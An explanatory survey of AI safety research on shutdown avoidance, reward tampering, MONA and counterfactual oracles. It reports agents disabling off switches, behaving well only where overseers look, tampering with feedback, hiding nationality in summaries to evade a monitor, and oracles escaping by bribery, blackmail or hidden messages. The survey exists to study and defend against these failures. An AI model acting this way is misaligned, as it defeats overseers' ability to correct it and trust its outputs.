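Orseau and Armstrong's example is a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for bringing in a box from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the overseer stops the robot and carries it in. For simplicity, suppose the robot does one job and there is no discounting. Suppose also that it can jam its stop button before going out, which lowers its reward by 0.1. The algorithms then arrive at these values.

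| Choice | Q-learning | Sarsa |
|---|---|---|
| Sort boxes indoors | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Go out for a box | 1 | 0.5 |
| Jam the button, then go out | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The Q-learning robot goes out and leaves the button alone, however often the overseer stops it. The Sarsa robot jams the button, and would stay indoors if it couldn't.

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if, in the limit, it acts as well as an agent that will never be interrupted again. They prove that Q-learning has this property and that Sarsa does not. Sarsa gains it if the update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the action that actually followed. They also show that an idealised agent able to learn any deterministic computable environment can have a slightly weaker form of the property. So a very capable learner need not resist interruption merely because interruption reduces its reward.

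The proofs require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so the overseer cannot intervene every time from the start. The probability of an override can approach one as learning continues but cannot reach it.

The result also depends on how the designers record an override. Orseau and Armstrong treat it as a different action that the agent temporarily takes. If the training data instead recorded that the robot tried to carry a box and got nothing, Q-learning would learn a value of only 0.5 for carrying a box, and it too would favour jamming the button.

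Overseers sometimes want an agent to take overrides into account. Orseau and Armstrong mention an agent that its operators stop every night at 2 a.m. It should not resist the interruption, but it should arrange its work so that stopping does little damage. An agent that learns as if nobody will ever stop it has no reason to plan for this. They suggest that this case may need a completely different solution.

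### Which algorithms learn to avoid overrides

The standard model of trial-and-error learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states, actions, transition probabilities, rewards and a discount. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, add one function, P_A(a | π, s), which is the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. Because the function depends on the whole policy, it can represent an overseer who examines the agent before letting it act. It can also represent a damaged motor.

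Langlois and Everitt put P_A into an influence diagram and find two ways an agent could gain by avoiding overrides. It can steer towards states where overrides are rarer, for instance by disabling an off switch, which they call an adversarial state incentive. Or it can shape its policy so that the overseer sees no reason to step in, which they call an adversarial policy incentive.

Q-learning produces neither the state incentive nor the policy incentive. It provably converges to the policy that would be best if no override ever happened, whatever P_A is. Sarsa has two versions. "Virtual" Sarsa draws the next action from the agent's own policy, like Orseau and Armstrong's corrected version, and also ignores overrides. "Empirical" Sarsa uses the action that was actually taken. It accounts for future overrides but not for an override of the present action, so it produces only the state incentive.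 Evolution strategies, which try variations of a whole policy and keep those that get the most reward, produce both incentives.

Earlier experiments by Leike and colleagues suggested that algorithms such as Q-learning ignore overrides because they can learn about one policy while following another. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about the policy it follows and still ignores overrides.

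To test the analysis, Langlois and Everitt built a small task with a flawed reward. The agent chooses whether to work in a simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other.

| Action | Reward in simulation | Reward in reality |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the task | 0 | 2 |
| Exploit the flaw | 1 | 3 |
| Abort | −3 | −3 |

When the agent is in reality, the overseer checks what the agent's policy would do in the simulation, and makes the agent abort if the policy would exploit the flaw there. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs, and the expected rewards follow from the rules.

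| Algorithm | Preferred place | In simulation | In reality | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | reality | exploits | tries to exploit, overseer aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulation | exploits | tries to exploit, overseer aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | reality | completes | exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that completed the task everywhere would have an expected score of 1.8. Agents trained with evolution strategies score higher by behaving well only where the overseer looks. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the worst-scoring agents may be preferable, since their repeated attempts make the flaw in the reward obvious.

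The algorithms were also tested in two grid worlds. In one, an overseer may stop the agent unless it first disables its off switch. In the other, the agent can drink whisky on its way to a goal, which earns a small reward but makes many of its later moves random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone and drank the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. An algorithm that ignores changes to its actions does so whether the overseer or the whisky causes them. Designers can get an agent that leaves the switch alone and avoids the whisky only by treating the random moves as part of how the world works and the overseer's interventions as changes to the agent's actions.

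The proofs assume that the agent stores a separate estimate for every state and action, which large neural networks do not. Language model training also usually relies on policy gradients, which make an action more likely if a high total reward followed it. An override lowers that total, so an early action that prevents one should get credit. By this reasoning, ordinary policy-gradient training is among the algorithms that learn to disable the switch.

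### Rating an action the agent did not take

An overseer can also correct an agent by rating its actions and using the ratings as the reward. Because the overseer can consider long-term consequences when rating, the algorithm can optimise each rating alone and ignore later rewards, which is called myopic optimisation. This gives the agent no reason to set up future opportunities to influence ratings, but the agent still gains from any action that immediately raises its own rating.

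*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents an algorithm that removes part of this remaining incentive. At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the same policy. The agent takes one, and the overseer rates the other, called the query. Training then changes the probability of the query, not that of the action the agent took.

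Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a rating of 1, or flatter the overseer, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. If the overseer rates the action taken, flattery gets 10 and work gets 1. Now suppose the overseer instead rates an action chosen independently of the one taken, and the agent flatters half the time. When asked about work, the overseer gives an average rating of 1 + 5 = 6, and when asked about flattery, 0 + 5 = 5. Work is ahead by 1, as it would be with honest ratings.

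The general proof for policy gradients is short. Write δ(k) for the honest rating of query k and c for the distortion caused by the action taken. The expected update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] · E[∇log π(k)].

The last factor is always zero because the probabilities of all the actions must add up to one, so the distortion drops out. E[c] can be separated from the rest only because the algorithm draws the two actions independently and the distortion is the same for every query.

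Uesato and colleagues consider that second assumption too strong for many real settings, because an action can raise the ratings of that same action, as when an agent persuades its overseer that persuasion is a good idea. Suppose flattery adds 10 only to ratings of flattery, and work is rated 1. If the agent flatters half the time, flattery gets an average rating of 5, so training favours it. If the agent flatters less than a tenth of the time, flattery's average rating falls below 1 and training makes it rarer still. Uesato and colleagues suspect that some guarantee of this kind holds, but they do not prove one.

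The experiments used a simulated 3D world in which the agent gathers apples and its feedback is stored as the distance between two blocks that the agent can push. An episode counted as tampering if the stored feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

| Training (policy gradients except in the first row) | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on rewards | 78% | 1.0 |
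| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

An agent whose feedback did not pass through the blocks earned 14.8 and also scored 6%, presumably because it sometimes bumped into the blocks. Most of the improvement came from short-sighted optimisation. The agents that learned from approval of their own actions tampered when they came across a block on their way, but did not go looking for one. Penalising tampering worked badly. An agent trained against a tampering detector learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered in 84% of episodes.

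The ratings in these experiments came from a network that had already learned the task from true rewards, and each figure averages only two training runs. Human raters would find decoupled ratings harder to give, because they would have to judge an action whose results they never see.

### Short steps with far-sighted approval

*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) keeps the short-sighted optimisation but lets the overseer rate the action the agent took. It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a strategy that the designers would not want and that needs two or more steps.

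Ordinary training chooses the action at step i to maximise r_i + γr_{i+1} + γ²r_{i+2} and so on to the end of the task. MONA maximises only

r_i + (the overseer's approval of step i),

where the approval is an estimate, made without seeing the results, of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose individual steps look useful to the overseer.

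The difference shows up in a diagram that has been unrolled, with separate nodes for each time step. Let X1 be the state of the world after the first action, including the overseer's opinions, and let X2 be the state after the second. R1 and R2 are the rewards, F1 is the overseer's approval of the first action, and H is the request that comes between the two steps. The first action, D1, can then affect training through four paths:

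- D1 → X1 → R1, the immediate reward.
- D1 → X1 → F1, the approval.
- D1 → X1 → X2 → R2, later reward from work that carries over.
- D1 → X1 → H → X2 → R2, later reward that depends on whether the overseer intervenes.

| Method | What it removes | Can D1 gain through H? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | nothing | yes |
| Q-learning, virtual Sarsa | H → X2, if the intervention is an override recorded as such | no |
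| Decoupled approval | R2, and the effect of the action taken on its own rating | no |
| MONA | R2 as a reward for D1 | no, unless the approval depends on H |

With R2 gone from the objective, no path leads from D1 through H to any reward that counts toward it. Farquhar and colleagues use the graphical test for instrumental control incentives to prove in general that a MONA agent has such an incentive on the current step's state and rewards but not on later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has one on all of them. The environment's causal links are unchanged, so the agent's first action may still change the overseer's later request, but training gives the action no credit for that effect.

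### The MONA experiments

Each of the three experiments lets an agent spoil a check on its work in one step and benefit from this in another, but none involves shutdown. Ordinary training used the same step-by-step ratings as MONA. The first two experiments used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash.

In the programming experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a problem and then a program, and it was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Another model rated whether each test was correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the agent trained the ordinary way was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted and submitted a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent submitted a program that sorts. Across ten runs of each method, the ordinary agents earned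 more reward on their own tests, but the MONA agents did better on separate tests that they never saw.

In the second experiment, each agent summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while the applicant's finances predicted it 70% of the time. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent reached about that level and the ordinary agent exceeded it, although a monitor found almost no mention of nationality in either agent's summaries. The ordinary agent had hidden nationality in its tone by describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers swapped the nationalities,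 the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not.

A mistake by the researchers makes it unclear whether the agent learned to evade its monitor. In one experiment they accidentally rewarded the agent for mentioning nationality, and the agent still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code across two steps, but not that the monitor caused it.

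The third experiment used a four-by-four grid. An agent gets 1 for each box it pushes into a hole, and a camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want one box in the hole, but the agent can push a box in front of the camera and then score with both. The researchers varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. With one step and accurate approval, it behaved as intended, and with a long enough horizon it learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all, but even with a lot of noise, at least one horizon gave good results without cheating. MONA also stopped an agent that started out always blocking the camera from doing so, which shows that it does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

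In the neural-network version of this experiment, the ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%, while the MONA agent cheated in no cases and behaved as intended in 99.9%. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports these figures from data that the MONA researchers released.

### What it costs

MONA almost by definition earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because it does not optimise the total. This helps when the measured reward is wrong, as in the programming experiment, but hurts when it is right. Farquhar and colleagues cite move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which top players first took for a blunder. An overseer would not have approved it, so MONA would probably not have learned it.

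How much performance MONA loses depends on the overseer's foresight. If the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the future reward that a human expert would earn, the agent does at least as well as the expert and can do better. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for later systems whose plans people cannot evaluate. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct.

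In both language-model experiments the approval was a simple check, and in the grid it came from a policy that already behaved as the designers wanted. Heath tried the harder case of approval learned from examples. The best run used two simple classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and one predicting cheating, and took the difference between them as the approval. The agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so this result is weak evidence about whether learned approval is safe. It does suggest that good approval is harder to obtain than it appears in the original experiments.

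### Influence within one step

MONA leaves the path D1 → X1 → F1 in place, and MONA's theorem implies that the agent has an incentive to control the approval. An agent can gain by making the overseer believe that an action will turn out well. It can also cheat within a single step, for example by writing a program that looks up the expected answers to the tests. Some language models trained on people's ratings have learned to manipulate those people, and rating one reply at a time does not prevent this.

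The length of a step therefore matters. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step the largest unit that the overseer can evaluate accurately, but shorter than anything in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. An agent that works alone for a day and gets one rating at the end has all day to shape the overseer's opinion, and all of that influence counts towards its reward. Decoupled approval would remove the credit for improving the overseer's mood in general, but not for arguing in favour of the action under review.

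The way the overseer arrives at the approval can also bring the incentive back. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model make the decision and used the result to rate the summary. The agent could no longer coordinate with its later self, but it learned to write summaries whose tone led the fixed model to the answer that earned it reward, and nationality affected decisions again. They warn that an overseer who relies on a prediction market could have the same problem, because traders might spot the hidden nationality and correctly forecast a high reward without saying why.

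In the persuasion example, suppose the overseer's approval is a forecast of future reward. Persuading the overseer then scores 8 and leaving the overseer alone scores 6, so even a perfectly short-sighted agent persuades. If the forecast leaves out the effect of persuasion on the overseer, persuading scores only 5 and the agent has no reason to do it. But overseers can leave out that effect only if they notice that the agent has influenced them. If they rate the action after the persuasion has worked, they may sincerely think that letting the agent continue was the right decision, and approve of whatever led to it.

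## Oracles rewarded only for answers that nobody reads

Another proposal is an AI that can only answer questions, usually called an oracle, unlike the agents discussed so far, which act in the world. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) describe it as a safety advantage that an oracle does not affect the world directly or plan far ahead. But people read its answers, which can change what they do.

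*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes that overseers have confined the oracle perfectly, so that it can influence the world only through its answers. A capable enough oracle might still get itself released by feigning benevolence, by bribery or blackmail, or through the side effects of its answers. The paper mentions informal games in which one person played the oracle and another the supervisor, and the oracle player won surprisingly often. *Risks and mitigation strategies for oracle AI* (Armstrong, 2013) notes that even if the oracle is never released, people may become dependent on it, which would make them reluctant to switch it off.

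Armstrong and O'Rourke model a worst case in which the oracle picks one output from a list, at least one output would lead to its release, and release brings the highest possible reward. Any competent reward maximiser would then pick an output that leads to its release. They justify this pessimism by arguing that a design that is safe in the hardest case will also be safe in easier ones.

The other worry needs no escape. Suppose a widely trusted oracle predicts that a company's shares will be worth nothing in a week. Investors pull out, the company goes bankrupt, and the oracle collects full reward for an accurate prediction. The usual name for this is a self-fulfilling prediction. The diagram is

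answer → readers → outcome → reward,

with another arrow straight from the answer to the reward, because the reward compares the answer with the outcome. The readers, who include the overseers, stand where the request H stood in the shutdown problem. A directed path runs from the answer through them to the reward, so the oracle may gain by influencing them.

### The erasure event

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle gets a reward only when nobody reads its answer. An episode goes as follows.

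1. The overseers ask a question, and the oracle gives an answer that they cannot yet see.
2. A random device decides, with some small probability, to erase the answer.
3. Usually there is no erasure. The oracle then gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only afterwards do the overseers read the answer.
4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic judge keeps a copy, waits for the outcome, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

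The oracle now gains nothing from a message that persuades the overseers to release it, because the episode ends with a reward of zero before they read it. It still has a reason to answer well, because it has to answer before the device determines whether anyone will read the answer.

The reward also has to favour the truth. Let F be the quantity the overseers ask about, such as a company's profit, and let o be the oracle's answer. A proper scoring rule S(F, o) is a formula whose expected value is highest when o equals the expected value of F. The most familiar one is −(F − o)², the squared error with a minus sign. More generally, any strictly convex function g (one whose graph curves upwards everywhere) gives a proper scoring rule:

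S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) g′(o).

If m is the expected value of F, the expected score is g(o) + (m − o) g′(o), which is the height at m of the tangent to g at o. Because g is strictly convex, it lies above each of its tangents except at the point of contact, so the expected score is below g(m) unless o = m.

Now let E be the erasure event, and let I_E be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is R = I_E S(F, o), so the oracle expects

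E[R] = P(E) · E[S(F, o) | E].

The probability P(E) doesn't depend on the answer, so it scales the value of every answer equally. And since nobody reads the answer in an erasure, the answer cannot affect the outcome: E[F | E, o] = E[F | E]. The best answer is therefore

o = E[F | E],

the outcome to expect if nobody reads the answer.

The overseers can ask several questions in one episode and add up the scores. They can also ask which of several outcomes is most likely and how likely it is, as long as g is increasing as well as convex. With g(o) = o², the oracle gets an expected score of 0.36 for naming an outcome that it correctly rates at 60% and 0.09 for naming one that it correctly rates at 30%, so it names the more likely outcome.

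### The two diagrams

Everitt and colleagues draw a separate diagram for each result of the random draw.

- If people read the answer, the path runs answer → readers → outcome. It stops there, because the reward is always zero.
- If there is an erasure, the answer and the outcome both have arrows to the reward, but no arrow leads from the answer to the readers.

Neither diagram has a directed path from the answer through the readers to the reward. A single diagram covering both cases would have one, since each link is present in some episodes, so the arrows alone could not rule out an incentive. The functions do rule it out. Suppose the answer stayed the same but the readers behaved as they would have after a different one. In an episode with an erasure, this changes nothing because the readers never see the answer, and in any other episode the reward is zero regardless. The expected reward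 is therefore the same, so there is no instrumental control incentive on the readers.

Everitt, Kumar and colleagues represent the design in one diagram by including the outcome twice, once as it is when people read the answer and once as it would have been if nobody had read it. The reward depends on the answer and the second copy of the outcome, which the answer cannot affect.

This amounts to a path-specific objective whose default action is to give no answer. Unusually, an experiment can measure the score, because during an erasure the judge receives the answer and everyone else receives nothing.

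### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design in a small demonstration. A neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, the companies earned 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If the prediction was public, each company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of its predicted profit.

If the oracle publishes a prediction of 6 for the company with a baseline of 6, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. If it publishes 7.8 instead, the company earns 4.2 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, so that prediction is wrong too. The only prediction that comes true once people have read it is 10.5, the solution of o = 4.2 + 0.6o. The table shows the reward for each prediction under the squared-error rule.

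| Prediction | Profit if published | Reward for an oracle that always gets one | Reward for the counterfactual oracle, after an erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7.8 | −3.24 | 0 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 | −1.17 | −3.24 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 | −20.25 |

An oracle that always gets a reward does best by predicting 10.5, which raises the company's profit by three-quarters, whereas the counterfactual oracle does best by predicting 6.

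The network learned this, and its error fell to zero in the episodes with erasures, the only ones it learned from, but not in the episodes with public predictions. With a perfectly trained oracle, each company's profit after a public prediction would be 1.3 times the prediction, so the mean squared error on these predictions would settle at about 19. The oracle would still rank the companies correctly, which may be all an investor needs.

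The demonstration confirms the derivation and shows how much accuracy is lost. It doesn't test safety, because a network that outputs one number about a fictional company can't manipulate anybody. Learning is also slow. If the device erases one answer in a hundred, collecting 1,000 training examples takes 100,000 questions.

### The judge and the questions

The derivation assumes that the oracle can influence neither the random device nor the judge. Armstrong and O'Rourke explicitly state the second condition. In the discussion under *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019), Alex Turner objected that the judge is a physical system, so a powerful oracle might affect it. Relying on a judge that is hard to hack is then much like relying on a box that is hard to escape.

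One reply was that the judge can be very simple. It stores the answer untouched and later measures how far it is from an independently recorded outcome, which leaves much less to attack than a human reader. This seems right, but an oracle that could break out of its box might still change the outcome to match its answer. Designers would need an oracle that minimises its error while treating the outcome as beyond its influence, even where it isn't. The post's writer came to see this as "a rather unnatural kind of agent" for training to produce.

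The judge also limits what people can ask, because it needs an outcome to compare with the answer, and that outcome has to arrive even though nobody has read the answer. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure. Long-range questions also work poorly. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues give the example of asking how to have a healthy climate in 100 years, where the reward would come a century later, too late to train the oracle.

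Commitments made in advance can widen the range of questions these oracles can usefully answer. Armstrong's 2019 *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, describes a funder with a million possible projects on AI safety. The funder promises that, after an erasure, they will fund two teams at random for a year and compare the results. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. Erasures are rare, so the funder seldom has to spend this money, but they must be willing to do so after every erasure. If the oracle learned that the promise was empty, its answers would no longer be about the teams' performance.

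One entrant suggested asking the oracle for the posts that would rank highest on an AI safety forum over some future period. Another suggested that the user promise to write their past self the most useful message possible a week after any erasure, and ask the oracle to predict that message.

### Asking again, and other people's oracles

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn overseers against asking a question again after its answer is erased. Let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of two oracles' answers. The overseers want the first oracle to report E[F | E₁, E₂], the expected outcome if nobody reads either answer. But if they ask a second oracle whenever the first one's answer is erased, the first oracle's best answer is E[F | E₁], which includes the effect of the second oracle's published answer.

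In the company example, suppose the second oracle publishes 6. The company earns 7.8, so the first oracle, which learns from episodes in which its own answer is erased, learns to answer 7.8. If the second oracle learns in the same way from episodes in which people read the first, it moves to 8.88. The answers go on rising, through 9.53 and 9.92, towards 10.5, which is the self-fulfilling prediction that the design was supposed to rule out. This happens even though neither oracle gains anything by influencing its readers.

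*Underspecification of Oracle AI* (Rubi and Johannes) describes the same process between rival companies. Suppose OpenAI and DeepMind each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts a world in which its own answer is hidden and the other's is public, so the only stable outcomes are pairs of predictions that come true together. If several such pairs exist, nobody has chosen which one the oracles will reach. Even one oracle can cause trouble if its operators rephrase a question whose answer was hidden and ask it again, because the second answer then affects the outcome that the judge uses to score the first.

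A comment on the 2019 post suggests fixing this by having everyone use the same random device. All the oracles' answers would then be withheld together, so each oracle would learn to predict what happens when nobody reads any of them. In the company example, both oracles would answer 6. A single operator could easily arrange this, but competing firms would have to coordinate, and all of them would lose their forecasts at the same time.

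Asking a *different* question after an erasure is harder to judge. One contest entry relied on it. A person answers the erased question with the oracle's help on smaller questions, and the judge compares the person's answer with the oracle's original one. A commenter worried that the oracle might slant the smaller answers to make the person's final answer easier to predict. The reply was that the oracle would gain nothing by slanting them, because each answer earns reward only for its own question. That holds if the oracle is indifferent to its other answers, as the design assumes.

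Rubi and Johannes also consider oracles that take account of other systems reasoning as they do. Suppose each of two counterfactual oracles could add instructions to its answer that, if people read and followed them, would secure a perfect score for the other oracle. Adding the instructions does nothing for the oracle that adds them. But if it expects the other to make the same choice, it may add them as its half of a bargain, which benefits it when nobody reads its own answer but people read the other's. Causal influence diagrams cannot show this because, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, the diagrams in effect assume an agent that considers only what its action causes, so no influence runs backwards from a decision.

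### A forecast for a world without the forecast

When everything works, the overseers read a prediction about a world in which they did not read it. Reading it often makes a negligible difference to the outcome, as with tomorrow's weather. In the company example, the difference was between 6 and 7.8. The difference matters most when people ask because they mean to act on the answer.

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, takes this as a reason to drop the counterfactual question. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise is false, so the answer "describes the wrong world". Heitzig would instead ask what will happen once people have read the answer, but several answers may then be correct. In Heitzig's example, a founder asks how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will see the reply. Announcing 10% would make 10% the correct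 probability, and the same is true of 80% and 90%. An oracle that picks one of the three decides the founder's future, though nothing in her question determines which one it should pick.

In Heitzig's solution, the oracle reports a set of values that a rule fixes in advance. The rule starts with the value that would result if the oracle gave no information, adds the value that would result if it announced that one, and keeps adding the outcomes of announcing every selection from the set until nothing new appears. Under some conditions on how people react, and if the oracle may report only intervals, the set runs from the no-information value to the self-fulfilling value that repeated asking would reach. For the company, it runs from 6 to 10.5.

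The startup example gives a less tidy result. Heitzig supposes that the startup has a 40% chance of success without information, and that ambiguous forecasts unsettle the founder. The smallest set then covers 10% to about 26%, plus scattered isolated values up to 40%, and leaves out both optimistic forecasts. A variant that must include every self-fulfilling value gives 10% to 90%, which doesn't favor any of them but tells the founder little. Either way, the answer still influences its readers, but the oracle is no longer free to choose how. The rule needs estimates of how people would react to announcements that nobody has made, and Heitzig leaves open how to get them.

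Others keep the counterfactual question but change the imagined world. Rubi and Johannes consider asking what would happen if the oracle did not exist. In that world people would probably build another one, which brings back the problem of several oracles. If oracles were impossible, the imagined world would be too unlike ours for the answers to serve some purposes. An answer might still contain useful research on AI safety, but not good policies for delaying advanced AI. Nobody knows how to train an oracle on a world that never occurs, either. Rubi and Johannes also suggest imagining a world where a simple forecaster with fixed predictions replaces the oracle. If that forecaster predicted 6, the oracle would answer 7.8, which is closer to the truth than 6 but still below the 8.88 that would follow from that answer.

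Holtman moves the erasure into the oracle's planning. The oracle always displays its answer, but it chooses that answer using a planning world where the screen stays blank. Holtman notes that if people in the planning world routinely turn to a second oracle when they see a blank screen, people in the real world will find the answers harder to interpret.

The imagined world can also contain a dangerous AI. A commenter on the contest described a case where such an AI takes over after an answer is erased and controls the outcome that the judge records. An accurate oracle would then print whatever outcome that AI chose. In the far more common case where people do read the answer, they would be reading a message from an AI that does not exist in their world. Longer answers and questions that reach further ahead leave more room for this. If later oracles answer questions that overlap with earlier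 ones, such a message could be passed back from decades ahead, one oracle at a time.

Another participant replied that the AI would have to spend effort in its own world to benefit itself in one it will never see, and might not do so. The commenter later suggested that operators could break the chain if, after an erasure, they stopped using oracles for as long as the period the question covers, with insurance to cover the lost income. Someone else in the discussion called it a fair concern that a message could still come from within the period a single question covers. The danger therefore depends on how likely a hostile AI is to arise soon after an erasure, which the oracle's reward does not determine.

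### Training an oracle

The 2019 post argues that a counterfactual oracle is, in machine-learning terms, a system that keeps learning to match recorded outcomes, with training episodes picked at random from the questions people really ask. Paul Christiano had described the same arrangement in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. Its advantage over training once on old data is that any question might become a training example, and the choice is made only after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict the choice, it cannot behave one way in training and another in use.

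Rubi and Johannes explain that in historical data, no answer from the oracle affected an outcome. A system trained on such data could learn to predict either what would happen without its answer or what will happen given its answer, since both fit the data equally well. Erasures distinguish the two because they include questions on which a published answer would have changed the result.

Even with random selection, the judge scores only accuracy, so two answers that differ only in how they would affect a reader get almost the same score. A message hidden in the third decimal place of a profit forecast, for example, would change the squared error by about a millionth. Training gives the system no incentive to include such a message, but it would hardly discourage one if the system had learned some goal of its own.

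The design also assumes that the oracle treats each question separately. An oracle that tried to maximise its total score over its lifetime could slant today's answer so that people ask easier questions tomorrow. If it were minimising its total error, it could try to stop them asking questions at all. Neither aim requires a reward in the episodes where people read the answers, so the erasures would not remove either one. Whether training favours such aims depends on the algorithm. Gradient descent on one episode's error does not reward an oracle for making later questions easier. A method that keeps whichever systems continue to succeed does reward this, much as evolution strategies favoured agents that disabled their off switch. Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that ordinary training yields oracles that treat each question separately, but they know of no way to guarantee it.

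*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor to the oracle designs that needs no erasures. The design trains a predictor only on a fixed dataset, and no training signal depends on the effects of its published predictions. Later observations of those effects can enter the training data for a future version, but they cannot reward or select the present one.

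The predictor estimates what would happen under the intervention of publishing each possible figure, and separate code selects which one to release. For the company, the estimate is 4.2 + 0.6o, so the code would presumably release 10.5, the figure that the counterfactual oracle avoids. If several figures would come true when published, the code selects among them by written criteria that people can inspect, such as the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig suggests the set-valued answer as another criterion.

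Bengio and colleagues also bound the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The bound is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, multiplied by a factor for how much training might favour them. They argue that both numbers are small, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training never rewards that coordination. The argument is plausible, but it depends on the second factor being small, and nobody has measured that factor in a real system.

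### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, keeps the path through the readers but restricts the answers the oracle can give. The oracle must choose from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe. In the extreme case, it can answer only yes or no, and neither answer is likely to persuade anyone to release it. For longer answers, the designers estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and keep the answers shorter than that.

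People always read these answers, so the overseers can also ask questions that can only be settled if someone reads the answer. For example, to choose between research projects, they can fund the oracle's pick and a random one, then reward the oracle for how much better its pick does, even if they judge that by instinct. But the oracle can again make self-fulfilling predictions. If the list of answers for the company contains 6 and 10.5, the oracle picks 10.5. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer stays the same whether or not the oracle gives one, and they warn most strongly against questions where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely.

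Splitting a long answer between several oracles can undo the protection. Suppose five bits is a safe length, but a question has 1,024 possible answers, so answering it takes ten bits. If two oracles supply five bits each and the overseers can check the answer only when they have both halves, the two halves may form a dangerous message that gets both oracles released. To prevent this, the overseers have to check and reward the first half before they ask for the second.

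Restricting an oracle to a short list of answers also does not remove its incentive to influence the overseers' decisions. In the contest discussion, one participant imagined a low-bandwidth oracle choosing between courses of action when a hostile AI that would give the oracle full reward is about to emerge. If one option would stop that AI, the oracle gets more reward by recommending another.

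## Influence that remains after the incentive is removed

An agent can influence its overseer without having an incentive to. In the version of the persuasion example where the conversation clarifies the task and adds 2 to the reward instead of subtracting 1, a path-specific objective scores silence at 6 and talking at 8. The agent therefore talks, which lowers the chance of a shutdown request from 0.4 to 0.1. An ordinary agent that talks to avoid shutdown lowers it by the same amount.

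The size of the direct gain from the conversation, g, hardly matters. The path-specific agent talks whenever g is above 0, while an ordinary agent talks whenever 9 + g is above 6, which means g is above −3. The two agents behave differently only if g lies between −3 and 0. A conversation with a g of 0.01 affects the overseer's decision as much as one with a g of 2.

The design still matters when the agent can choose between conversations. Suppose a plain conversation adds 2 to the reward and leaves the chance of a request at 0.4, while a charming one adds only 1.9 and lowers the chance to 0.1. An ordinary agent expects 8 from the plain conversation and 10.9 from the charming one, so it uses charm. The path-specific agent scores them at 8 and 7.9, so it talks plainly. It never gives up reward to become more persuasive, but it doesn't avoid influence that its work happens to produce. Farquhar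 and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained this way may still systematically affect the delicate state as a side effect.

Some of this influence is welcome, since a conversation that clears up a misunderstanding may prevent a needless shutdown. But the fall from 0.4 to 0.1 doesn't show whether the overseer was better informed or only reassured.

### Two indifferent chatbots that manipulate their users

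The causally indifferent chatbot manipulated its users to collect a small bonus, which left them worse off than an immediate shutdown would have. Carey and Everitt show that utility indifference fails in the same case. The bonus is γ, which can be any positive number, and the chatbot also gets a reward of 1 for continuing when the user lets it.

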